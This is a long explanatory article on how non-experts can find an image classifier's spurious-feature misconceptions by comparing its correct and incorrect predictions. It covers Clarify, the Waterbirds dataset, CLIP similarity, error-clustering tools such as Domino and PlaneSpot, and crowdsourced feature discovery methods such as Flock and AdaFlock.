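# Helping non-experts find a model's misconceptions by comparing its correct and incorrect predictions

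## What a model's misconception is and how its errors reveal it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label naming one class from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Engineers gather pictures that already have the right label (the training set), and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with those labels. The result is a trained model, and nobody has written down the rule it uses to choose a label. Photographs of gulls and ducks mostly have water in them, so a model can reach the right labels by responding to the water and hardly at all to the bird. Such a model will still label gulls at sea correctly, but it will tend to fail when a gull stands in front of trees.

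In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) call this kind of fault a misconception. Their system, also called Clarify, lets people look at a model's correct and incorrect predictions and describe what goes wrong in a short phrase. A misconception is a model's consistent reliance on a feature that does not define the class, which leads to repeated, similar errors. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output, such as the shape of a beak, a colour or the scenery. Water is a spurious feature of waterbirds because it is correlated with the class in the training data but is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird. A model relies on water if changing only the water, while keeping the bird and its pose the same, tends to change the prediction.

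None of this requires a mistake in the training. The standard procedure looks for the internal numbers θ that make the average penalty over the N training pictures as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; θ) the model's output, and ℓ a penalty for outputs that differ from the label. Lee and colleagues add an unrecorded attribute sᵢ, such as the picture's background. If sᵢ correlates with yᵢ in most of the training set and is easier to detect in the pixels than the species, a model that depends on sᵢ will have a small average penalty, because the formula has no term that penalizes that dependence.

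Models also have misconceptions about subjects other than birds. In an example from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model shown a picture of a person with an umbrella may answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is plainly out. The paper also cites work on pneumonia detectors that may respond to metal tokens in the image, which have nothing to do with the disease.

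### Why average accuracy hides the problem

The usual test case is a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

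| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The test images are split evenly between backgrounds within each kind of bird, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. But when Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives the score a developer would see if the test data resembled the training data. Under that weighting, a program that used only the background would score 95.0%.

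In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ordinarily trained model scored 96.0% on average, one point above what it could have scored using the background alone. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was only 63.4%. The average can stay high despite such errors because it is weighted by group size. If the worst group was the smallest one, waterbirds on land, getting 36.6% of those birds wrong would lower the average by only about 0.4 points.

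Average accuracy depends on the mix of test images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) used a test set balanced across all four groups. Simple classifiers on two widely used image models averaged 79.8% and 83.6%, with worst-group accuracies of 61.6% and 67.4%. Giving the rare groups equal weight makes part of the problem visible in the average. Most developers have no such test set, because they would have to know beforehand that the background needs balancing.

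The ordinarily trained Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues shows its errors only on a validation set, meaning labelled examples that the developers kept out of training to inspect the model's predictions on them. The model got 100% of its training images right in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but was only 60.0% accurate on the worst group at test time. A model of this size can fit its few exceptions one by one without learning anything that carries over to new pictures.

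Low accuracy in one group is a sign that the model relies on the background. Removing the background gives more direct evidence. *ExMap* reports that when it was removed from the test pictures, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Some of that fall may be because birds look odd without a background, since a model retrained to resist the background also dropped, from 94.6% to 64.7%. But the ordinary model's drop was 24 points larger, and that difference is harder to explain by the pictures' oddness. Some of the dataset's labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled "waterbird" are really landbirds, so a few of the model's apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

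Two other datasets recur in this research. CelebA contains images of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Hair colour is correlated with gender in this dataset, since only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. ImageNet is a general collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and it has no predefined groups on which to check a model.

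### Whether newer models still have the problem

The background and surrounding objects in a picture can affect a model's predictions, at least in the models researchers have tested for this. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, placed the same bird on different backgrounds and found that this changed the confidence of three image-and-text models, measured as the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a picture, adding objects to photographs without changing the main subject. An object associated with a different class, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, lowered accuracy, while an object that suits the subject did little or no harm.

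In 2025 Yang and colleagues tested fifteen general-purpose models, including o3 and GPT-4o, on 124 questions where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Accuracy was 35 to 67 points lower than on ordinary questions. The choice of questions may have inflated these gaps, since they were picked from GPT-4o's own mistakes and GPT-4o had the largest gap. But on newly generated pictures with the same misleading features, the gaps were still 30 to 50 points. The 124 questions were what remained of 11,225 errors after a strict filter that included human review, so the results show how badly models can do when a known spurious feature is misleading, but give little indication of how often models encounter such cases.

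Zaazou and Thomas made progress on repairing misconceptions by adding a stage of training in which a model has to give the same object the same internal representation on many random backgrounds. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 90%, even when the later training data contained no exceptions. But the method does not apply where the spurious feature is part of the object, as with the faces in CelebA, and its users must already suspect the background. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), finding out which associations a model has picked up is still an open challenge because nobody knows in advance what they are.

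### Reading the misconception off the errors

Clarify's teaching example shows how a person can find such an association without a list of candidates. A model has to tell squares from ovals. The screen shows only squares, with those the model labelled correctly on the left and those it labelled as ovals on the right. All the squares on the left are blue and all those on the right are red, so the viewer concludes that the model relies on colour.

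This comparison works because every picture on the screen is a square, so shape cannot explain why the model gets some right and others wrong. Some other property must differ between the two sides, and that property is a candidate for the feature the model uses. The candidate also predicts how the model will treat pictures that are not on the screen. If the model takes blue things for squares, for example, it should get blue ovals wrong. A display that mixed all the model's errors together would be much harder to interpret, because it would include both red squares and blue ovals, which share neither colour nor shape.

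The same arrangement works for birds. The display would show only waterbirds, with the correct predictions on one side and the errors on the other. If the model relies on the background, the correct side will have mostly water backgrounds and the error side mostly trees. The split will be less clean than it was for the squares. The ordinarily trained model above classified well over half of even its worst group correctly, so some waterbirds among trees will appear on the correct side.

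A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as "waterbirds among trees". A slice on which the model does badly is a hard subpopulation. The model may do badly for reasons other than a misconception. Blurred photographs, for example, are hard because information is missing. A property shared by the errors therefore suggests that the model relies on a spurious feature, but does not prove it.

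### Connecting a phrase to pictures

Once the viewer has typed "red", Clarify has to find the pictures that the word fits, and nobody has labelled the pictures by colour. It uses a model called CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. CLIP has two parts. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and considers all N × N possible pairs. It adjusts both parts so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs do not.

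The measure of "similar directions" is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image I with vector e_I and a text T with vector e_T,

sim(I, T) = (e_I · e_T) / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but if they had only two, a picture at (0.6, 0.8) and a phrase at (1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.6. This number, called the CLIP similarity of the phrase and the picture, is useful for ranking pictures against one another, but it is not the probability that a picture contains the thing described. Clarify treats pictures that score above a chosen threshold as matching the phrase.

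A measurement by Zaazou and Thomas helps explain why one phrase can pick out a background. They compared CLIP's vector for an object on a background with the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the background alone. Across 300,000 such composites, the similarity averaged around 0.8, higher than for models trained only to name objects. The background therefore remains a fairly separate part of the vector, and a word like "forest" can match it whatever bird is in front. Lee and colleagues built their bird classifier by training one final layer on top of fixed CLIP vectors, so the classifier could depend on the same background information that the phrase matches.

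### Why ask people without machine-learning training

The established remedies for spurious features need extra information about individual images. For Waterbirds, that means either labeling whether each training image contains water or collecting new images in which bird type and background are not correlated. Lee and colleagues cite a measurement by Chang, Yang and Igarashi, whose annotators took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that pace, labeling the background of every Waterbirds training image would take about three and a half hours, which is manageable. Labeling one feature across ImageNet would take more than 900 hours, and someone would first have to know which feature to label. Writing a single phrase that applies to a whole class takes far less time, if people can find the right phrase, and many did within a few minutes in Clarify's trial.

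Spotting a model's misconception can require knowledge of the subject without requiring any knowledge of machine learning. Anyone who knows a little about birds can see that water is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird, and a radiographer can recognise a metal token in an X-ray for what it is. Lee and colleagues also argue that people are often better at spotting mistakes than at stating rules. Few people could write down what makes a gull look like a gull, but most can tell that a model goes wrong when there are trees in the background. The argument is weaker when a failure is hard to describe briefly or takes specialist knowledge to notice. The right person to ask is then a specialist in the subject, who may know just as little about machine learning.

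The remaining reason is more about fairness than efficiency, since people affected by a model's decisions have an interest in being able to say where it fails. Lee and colleagues connect user correction with public trust, and they group their system with earlier tools that let ordinary users and communities audit algorithms. It is reasonable to hope that correction builds trust, but their trial measured the accuracy of the corrected models, not trust.

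A developer first trains a model in the ordinary way and runs it on the validation set. For one class at a time, the interface shows some examples the model predicted correctly beside some it got wrong. A person compares the two groups and completes a sentence about what the AI is often wrong on, usually in a word or two. The program computes the CLIP similarity between that description and each validation image of the class, splits the images into those that match and those that do not, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the description separates errors from correct predictions. If the score is low, the person rewords the description or looks for another difference. Somebody should then check that the model really relies on the described feature, for instance by changing only that feature, a step that Clarify leaves out. Finally, the program uses the description to split the training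 images of that class in the same way and retrains the model to do well on both parts.

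## Choosing which correct and incorrect predictions to show

A validation set can hold thousands of pictures, but a person will look at only a few dozen, so whether they can spot the pattern in a model's errors depends on which ones they see. A poor selection can hide a misconception that causes most of the errors, or make unrelated errors look like a pattern.

### Keeping to one true class

The class that stays fixed on Clarify's screen is the true class, meaning the label that people gave the picture, which may differ from the label the model output. For a bird classifier that relies heavily on the background, the four possible outcomes would look roughly like this:

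| | Model outputs "waterbird" | Model outputs "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| True waterbird | Waterbirds, mostly on water | Waterbirds, mostly among trees |
| True landbird | Landbirds, mostly on water | Landbirds, mostly among trees |

Such a table of true classes against predicted classes is called a confusion matrix. Each row shows one kind of bird on different backgrounds, and each column shows different kinds of bird on the same background. Lee and colleagues build each page from one row.

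A developer could easily make the mistake of comparing correct and incorrect predictions that share the same predicted label. If the page split everything the model labelled "landbird" into right and wrong answers, both sides would show birds among trees. A viewer looking for the difference would notice webbed feet or the shape of the bill, which distinguish waterbirds from landbirds but do not explain why the model failed.

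Restricting each comparison to one true class works less well when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the errors in one row can have dozens of different wrong labels, and Clarify shows them all together on the right-hand side. If the model mislabels one sliding door as a car and another as a window, the two errors may have different causes, so the viewer has to notice that the right-hand side contains more than one kind of error.

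### Picking the classes to inspect

In Clarify's trial, each participant worked on the class with the highest error rate in each dataset, such as the blond class in the celebrity faces dataset. This is a sensible default because it gives people plenty of errors to look at, but a high error rate may come from bad labels rather than a misconception.

To avoid inspecting all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Lee and colleagues narrowed them down automatically. They dropped classes on which the model's accuracy was below 0.2 or above 0.8. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so these limits leave at least ten correct predictions and ten errors to compare. For each remaining class, one program captioned the pictures and another extracted up to 50 keywords from the captions. Clarify's error score then measured how well each keyword separated the wrong predictions from the correct ones. The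 researchers ranked the classes by their highest keyword score and inspected the top 100 by hand, with the ten highest-scoring keywords on screen as suggestions. They recorded a spurious feature for 31 of these classes.

The ranking saves a lot of time, but a high rank is only a reason to look at the class, because when a program tries 50 keywords on 50 pictures, some keywords will separate the errors fairly well by luck. The ranking also depends on the captions. A caption is more likely to mention a car than to mention that the photographer stood unusually close, so a class could rank low even if the model has a misconception about viewpoint.

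### When counterexamples are rare

Even a well-chosen class can hide a misconception if the validation set has too few counterexamples, meaning pictures in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. A waterbird among trees is a counterexample for a model that relies on water. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 pictures of waterbirds, and the model gets 1% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the counterexamples wrong. The expected errors depend on how many counterexamples there are:

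| Counterexamples in 1,000 pictures | Errors on counterexamples | Other errors | Share of errors showing the pattern | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 5 | 98% | 70% |
| 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 76% | 96% |
| 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 38% | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 99% |

Every row describes the same model with the same misconception. With 50 counterexamples, about 30 of the 40 errors show a bird among trees, so a random dozen errors would include about nine of them. With 10 counterexamples, only about 6 of 16 errors fit the pattern, and a random dozen would include four or five, mixed with blurred pictures, distant birds and wrong labels. The pattern accounts for half the errors when there are about 16 counterexamples. With no counterexamples, no arrangement of the screen can reveal the misconception. Accuracy rises as the counterexamples become fewer, so the model scores highest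 on the validation set where its misconception is hardest to see.

The correct predictions help most in the difficult case, with 10 counterexamples. The model gets about four of these right, so trees appear in only 4 of roughly 984 correct predictions (0.4%), compared with 38% of the errors. A dozen correct predictions chosen at random would usually include no trees, so seeing trees in four or five of a dozen errors gives the viewer a real clue. Someone who sees only the errors has to guess how common trees are among the other waterbirds.

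These figures also show why benchmark results may be too encouraging. The row with 50 counterexamples matches the Waterbirds training set, and the row with 500 matches its evenly split test set. If a validation set had the same mix as the test set, almost any selection of errors would reveal that the model relies on the background. A developer who sets aside part of an ordinary collection will usually have far fewer counterexamples.

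Clarify's filter for ImageNet has a related weakness. It would exclude a class on which the model was 96% accurate, even if one misconception caused three quarters of the errors. The 31 spurious features therefore come from classes on which the model was wrong at least a fifth of the time. A misconception that causes few errors on ImageNet's photographs could go unnoticed and still reduce the model's accuracy on pictures from elsewhere.

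Collecting more pictures of the same kind does not change the proportions. In a set of 10,000 waterbirds with 100 counterexamples, the pattern would still account for only 38% of the errors. But that would be about 60 errors, which may be enough for a program to identify them as a group.

### Random samples and clusters of errors

Lee and colleagues do not specify how their interface chooses the pictures it shows from each side. A random sample is the simplest choice, and it shows each kind of error about as often as it occurs. The alternative is to cluster the pictures first, so that similar ones appear together. In the case with 10 counterexamples, a good clustering would group the six waterbirds among trees, so the viewer would not have to pick them out of a mixed set of sixteen.

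Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, cluster the validation pictures by their content, their true label and the model's prediction. Their program first turns every picture into a CLIP vector, so that pictures with similar content lie close together. It then fits a mixture model, a statistical description in which the data come from several overlapping groups. Each group has a size, a region of the vector space where its pictures tend to lie, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. The program looks for the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

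Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is the j-th group, zᵢ the vector of picture i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The program alternates between estimating the probability that each picture belongs to each group and using those probabilities to update the groups' sizes, regions and mixes.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content. For example, a picture that the model labelled "landbird" might match two equally large groups equally well in content and true label, but 80% of the predictions in the first group are "landbird" and only 10% in the second. With γ at 0, the prediction has no influence and the picture is equally likely to belong to either group. With γ at 1, the odds are 8 to 1 for the first group, and with γ at 2 they are 64 to 1. A high value separates different kinds of error, but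 the pictures within a group may have less in common.

Finally, Domino attaches a phrase to each group. It averages the vectors of the group's pictures, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, and picks from a prepared list the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of waterbirds would often be just "waterbird". Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives an example in which Domino found two groups of car pictures that an ImageNet model recognised poorly, cars photographed from the inside and racing cars. Both are unusual pictures of cars, so they look more like gaps in the model's training data than like misconceptions.

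PlaneSpot, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced, works on one true class at a time, as Clarify does. It uses the classifier's own numbers instead of CLIP's:

1. For each picture of the class, PlaneSpot takes the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its output.
2. It compresses each list to two numbers, which give the picture a position on a flat map where similar pictures tend to be neighbours.
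3. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the true class, multiplied by a weight that the user can set. Wrongly labelled pictures have low confidence and so move away from correctly labelled ones with similar content.
4. It fits a mixture model to these three numbers and chooses the number of clusters by a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.
5. It ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors.

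The ranking multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of errors, which favours reasonably large clusters with high error rates. A cluster of 40 pictures with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A cluster of five pictures that are all wrong scores 5, and one of 300 pictures with 30 errors scores 3. Ranking by error rate alone would put the cluster of five first, and ranking by number of errors alone would put the cluster of 300 first.

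### How well clustering finds the pattern

Plumb and colleagues tested both programs on faults they had planted. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares, giving wrong labels to every training picture of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. They counted a fault as found if a program's clusters covered at least 80% of the affected pictures, ignoring clusters in which fewer than 80% of the pictures were affected. PlaneSpot found 88% of the faults on average and Domino 64%. On real photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%, the figures were 48% and 38%. Both programs did worse when a model had several faults, and they often merged separate faults into one cluster. They also did worse on faults that affected fewer pictures. Clustering is therefore less likely to help when a validation set has few counterexamples, even though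 viewers need the most help with the rarest patterns.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested wrong labels and misleading correlations as separate causes of failure. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some had unreliable labels, and some went against a correlation between the class and another feature. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with rare or badly labelled slices, its clustering was about twice as accurate as the next best method. But on slices that went against a correlation, dividing the pictures into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better.

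That last result is the most relevant to misconceptions, and it favours the plain display. Clarify's page shows one row of the confusion matrix, with the wrong answers pooled. If a single correlation causes most of the errors in a cell, the cell is already a good group, and clustering can only split it or mix in other pictures. The test involved no people and measured how many of the top ten pictures in a group belonged to the known slice, so it does not show what a viewer would notice. Still, it seems reasonable to start with a random sample of one class and cluster the errors only when they look like a mixture.

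Clusters can also give a false impression of how bad a problem is. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors may return only the pictures the model gets wrong, and the viewer would conclude that the model always fails when people are present. A group of unrelated errors also misleads, because it may have no shared description for the viewer to find. A clear theme isn't enough either, because people in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) could describe most of a group's pictures correctly and still be wrong about where the model fails.

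A contrast display reduces the zebra problem only if it includes relevant correct predictions. If zebras with people are uncommon in the class, a random sample of correct predictions might contain none, and the false impression would remain. The remedy is to show both a random sample from the class and correctly labelled pictures that resemble the cluster. PlaneSpot makes this easier because it clusters all pictures of the class, including those the model got right.

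### Sets of errors and summaries of them

Showing many errors at once might help people see what the errors have in common, or it might overwhelm them. *FeatureInsight* (Brooks, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested this with text. The study's tool helps people improve a web page classifier by inventing new features for it. Each feature is a group of related words whose presence the classifier can use to choose a label. Users study documents that the classifier got wrong and think of words that would have helped.

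Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, describes an experiment with four versions of the tool. In each version, people compared either individual documents or whole sets, and saw either the raw text or a visual summary of it. The researchers recorded how well the classifier performed with the new features, how many features people created and which version they preferred.

Visual summaries led to better features, and the differences in classifier performance were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Sets were useful only together with summaries. People also preferred summaries to raw text, and they preferred sets only when the sets came with summaries. This makes sense for documents, since reading twenty web pages to find what they have in common is tedious and a summary reduces the reading.

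It is less clear whether the result applies to Clarify, which shows sets of raw pictures. People can take in a page of photographs much faster than a page of documents, so a set of pictures may need no summary. The intended users also differ, since Microsoft's *Visualization for Machine Teaching* describes FeatureInsight as a tool for machine learning practitioners, who may know better than a newcomer what makes a useful feature. A summary might be worth testing for pictures that take longer to read, such as medical scans.

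There is some evidence that the way people browse images affects which errors they find. In *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) asked 20 employees of a large technology company to search construction-site video for frames that a model had got wrong. About a third of them had used machine learning for vision tasks. Ten could use only a query language, with a researcher's help. The other ten also had a timeline of the model's predictions and a scatterplot comparing two models.

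The researchers sorted the suspected causes of error into 11 types, such as poor light or motion blur. When the task was to judge a worker's size in the picture, an average of 5.6 people in the group with the charts found each type, compared with 3.6 in the other group. The group with the charts also collected about three times as many pictures per type, but this difference is less informative because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The study supports giving people an overview of the predictions, but it does not separate the effects of the timeline and the scatterplot.

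### Whether the contrast itself helps

None of these experiments measures what people gain from seeing correct predictions beside the errors. Everyone in Clarify's trial saw both kinds of prediction, so there is no group to compare them with. Participants compared documents in all four versions of FeatureInsight, which differed only in how many documents they showed and how they presented them. Song and colleagues compared charts with queries.

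Comments from Clarify's participants suggest that they used the display in different ways. One looked for "what was different about the incorrect images", as the layout is meant to encourage. Others described looking for features that the wrong pictures shared, which they could have done with the errors alone. Some of the phrases participants entered also suggest that they were not comparing the two sets. On the bird task, these included "birds", "wings" and "eyes", which describe the correctly labelled pictures just as well as the errors.

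In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and show both groups the same errors. One group would also see correct predictions of the same class, while the other would see the same number of extra errors. Both groups would have the same time to study the pictures. The researchers could then compare how well the two groups' descriptions predicted the model's errors on new pictures. Researchers have compared errors alone with errors beside correct cases when a language model writes the description, but people may respond differently to the added examples.

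Showing correct predictions alongside the errors should help most when the errors share a feature that is common throughout the class. If nearly all zebra photographs contain grass, nearly all the misclassified ones will too, and a person who sees only the errors may well write "grass" as the explanation. Seeing grass in the correct predictions as well would rule that out immediately. Correct predictions may add less for familiar subjects. Most people already know that ducks are usually on water, so they would find a page of misclassified ducks among trees odd even without seeing the correct ones. People lack this knowledge about unfamiliar material, so an experiment that used only everyday photographs could underestimate the value of showing correct predictions.

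## Asking people to put the difference into words

After comparing a model's correct predictions with its errors, a person still has to write a phrase that describes how they differ. The phrase should fit several of the errors but not every picture in the class. People find such phrases more easily when they compare examples than when they look at them one at a time. Psychologists observed a similar effect well before anyone built an interface that uses it.

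### What comparison does for understanding

In psychology, analogical encoding means comparing two partly understood situations to work out what they have in common. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2004), in *Analogical Encoding*, tested it on 124 management consultants attending a negotiation course. All read two short cases about contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on a future event. Half had to compare the cases and describe the parallels, while the other half described each case separately. The consultants then negotiated in pairs in a new scenario where a contingent contract was the best solution. Of the pairs who had compared the cases, 59% used a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs.

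The consultants who compared the cases also explained the idea better, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.98 for the rest. Both groups spent about the same time on the material, typically 45 to 60 minutes. Fewer than one in five of the lower-scoring group connected the two cases at all, although they read one straight after the other. Even motivated professionals seem to compare very little unless someone asks them to.

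In a second experiment, business students got one case and a plain statement of the principle behind it. Among pairs who had compared the case with the principle, 44% used a contingent contract, versus 19% of pairs who had studied them separately. Almost nobody in the second group noticed that the case illustrated the principle. For an interface, this suggests that newcomers will learn more from a worked example, such as the blue and red squares, than from a general warning about spurious features.

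Related experiments also suggest that comparing cases helps. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) found that teams who analysed two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) found that people used the strategy more often when they had more help with the comparison.

The negotiators compared two cases of the same principle and looked for what they shared. Someone using Clarify's contrast display also looks for what the errors share, but has to find what distinguishes them from the correct predictions as well. The negotiation experiments provide direct evidence only about finding what cases share.

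### Guessing first and explaining afterwards

In 2015 Cheng and Bernstein, in *Flock*, applied analogical encoding to machine learning. Their system, Flock, builds classifiers from features that paid online workers suggest. When the researchers simply asked workers what makes a joke popular, they got answers like "it makes me laugh". Flock asks for comparisons instead:

1. The system picks one example at random from each of two classes, such as a painting by Monet and one by Sisley, and shows them to a worker without labels.
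2. The worker guesses which is which and writes down how they differ.
3. With 100 pairs and three workers per pair, Flock collects about 300 reasons. A program sorts them into 50 clusters by their wording.
4. Other workers turn each cluster into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this person shifting their eyes a lot?", and vote on the best version.
5. Workers answer the chosen questions for every example, and a learning program decides how much weight each answer gets.

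In early versions, Cheng and Bernstein showed workers the labels and only asked them to explain the labels. They report that hiding the labels made workers think harder about the differences. Clarify sorts the pictures into correct and incorrect from the start, but with a similar display, people could first guess which ones the model got wrong.

The evaluation covered six tasks, each with 200 or 400 examples split equally between two classes, so random guessing would be right half the time:

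| Task | Workers guess directly | Automatic features only | Workers' features only | Both kinds of feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 87% | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 56% | 63% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose | 60% | 57% | 65% | 71% |
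| Truth or lie on video | 53% | none tested | 61% | none tested |

The automatic features were simple ones, such as pairs of neighbouring words or compressed colour values, and today's models would be much harder to beat. The more lasting result is that classifiers built on the workers' features did better than the workers' own guesses. Workers could barely tell lies from truth, but a classifier using their observations was right 61% of the time.

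Workers were evidently better at noticing features than at judging how much they mattered. Cheng and Bernstein asked ten workers per task to rank ten features by importance, then compared the rankings with how strongly each feature correlated with the correct labels. Agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For jokes, repetition was the strongest predictor, but on average workers ranked it last. It therefore makes sense to let people propose descriptions and then check those descriptions against the data.

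Flock's evaluation doesn't show how much the comparison itself contributed, because no group of workers suggested features from single examples. The random pairing was also a weakness because, as Cheng and Bernstein note, differences stand out more between similar examples. Differences in layout would be easier to see between two articles on the same subject. Clarify gets some of this benefit by showing only one true class at a time.

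### Which two are similar, and why?

In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) tested comparison against single examples. They first asked ten workers to tag ten video clips of sign language, all performed by the same bearded man. The workers produced 33 tags, such as "beard" and "gesture", all of which applied equally well to every clip. When workers saw three clips and had to say which two were similar and why, they gave answers like "one handed", which separates some signs from others.

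Random sets of three soon produce repeated answers. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, three random faces will all be the same sex a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, "both are men" or "both are women" is a correct answer, and people tend to give it because it is obvious. With the sign-language clips, 60% of the answers were about whether the sign used one hand or two.

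Zou and colleagues avoided this by choosing each set of three in light of earlier answers. Once someone has named a feature, workers label every example for it, and the program stops showing sets that any known feature already splits two against one. After "male" and "female", for instance, it shows only three men or three women, so people have to find something else. The researchers counted the distinct features that each method found in 35 questions, ignoring any feature that applied to almost all or almost none of the examples:

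| Method | Sign language | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples, chosen adaptively | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Three examples, chosen at random | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Two examples, chosen adaptively | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| One example to tag | 9 | 13 | 12 |

These are averages of only two runs, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Random sets of three beat tagging on all three collections, so comparison helped even without adaptive selection. Choosing the sets adaptively added a further gain at least as large. Pairs did badly because a few features were enough to tell every pair apart, which left the program with no useful pairs to show people.

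Adaptive choice matters more as the number of features grows, as a simple model shows. Suppose there are M independent features, each present in half of a very large collection, and people always name the most noticeable feature that is present in exactly two of the three examples. A given feature meets this condition in a random set with probability 3 × (1/2)² × (1/2) = 3/8. The adaptive method then needs at most 8M/3 questions on average. With random sets, people name the least noticeable feature only when no other feature meets the condition, so the average number of questions is at least 1.6 to the power M − 1. For 20 features, the adaptive method needs at most about 53 questions on average, while random sets need more than 7,500.

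The same idea could help when a model has more than one misconception. After someone writes "forest", the display could hide the errors that match it and prompt them to describe the rest. Clarify lets people enter as many phrases as they like, but it doesn't change the pictures after each one, and it uses only the highest-scoring phrase for each class in retraining.

### Letting the classifier's errors choose the examples

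Zou and colleagues' method looks for any differences, whether or not they help a classifier. *AdaFlock* (Takahama, Baba and colleagues, 2017) combines Flock's questions with boosting, which trains a series of small classifiers, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In each round, workers see several examples of both classes and write yes-or-no questions to tell the classes apart. Other workers answer the questions for all the training examples, and a new small classifier learns from the answers.

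The chance of an example appearing in the next round depends on its weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ H(xᵢ)))

Here yᵢ is the true class, written as +1 or −1, and H(xᵢ) is the combined output of the classifiers so far. The sign of the output gives the predicted class, and its size gives the strength of the prediction. An example that the classifiers get right with an output of size 2 has a weight of 0.12. An example that they get wrong with an output of the same size has a weight of 0.88, so the program is about seven times as likely to show it as the first example.

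Takahama and colleagues tried this on paintings by Monet and Sisley and on videos of real and posed smiles, collecting 100 features for each. Accuracy on the paintings was 82.0%, compared with 75.5% when workers wrote all 100 features in one go. On the smiles it was 78.0%, compared with 71.5%. Each difference is only 13 of the 200 test examples, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some of the gain came from single questions that appeared late. In the fifth round, someone asked whether a painting showed the ground, which raised test accuracy by about 10 points. The English-language paper *AdaFlock*, which followed in 2018, presents the method as a way to get good features at a reasonable cost.

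Like Clarify, AdaFlock directs people's attention to what the current model gets wrong. But AdaFlock's workers try to tell two classes apart, while Clarify's users try to tell errors from correct predictions within one class.

### Naming faults instead of rules

The answers also have opposite uses, since Flock and AdaFlock let the classifier use a suggested feature, while Clarify treats it as something the classifier should stop depending on. Lee and colleagues call the latter kind of answer negative knowledge, or knowledge of what a model should not learn.

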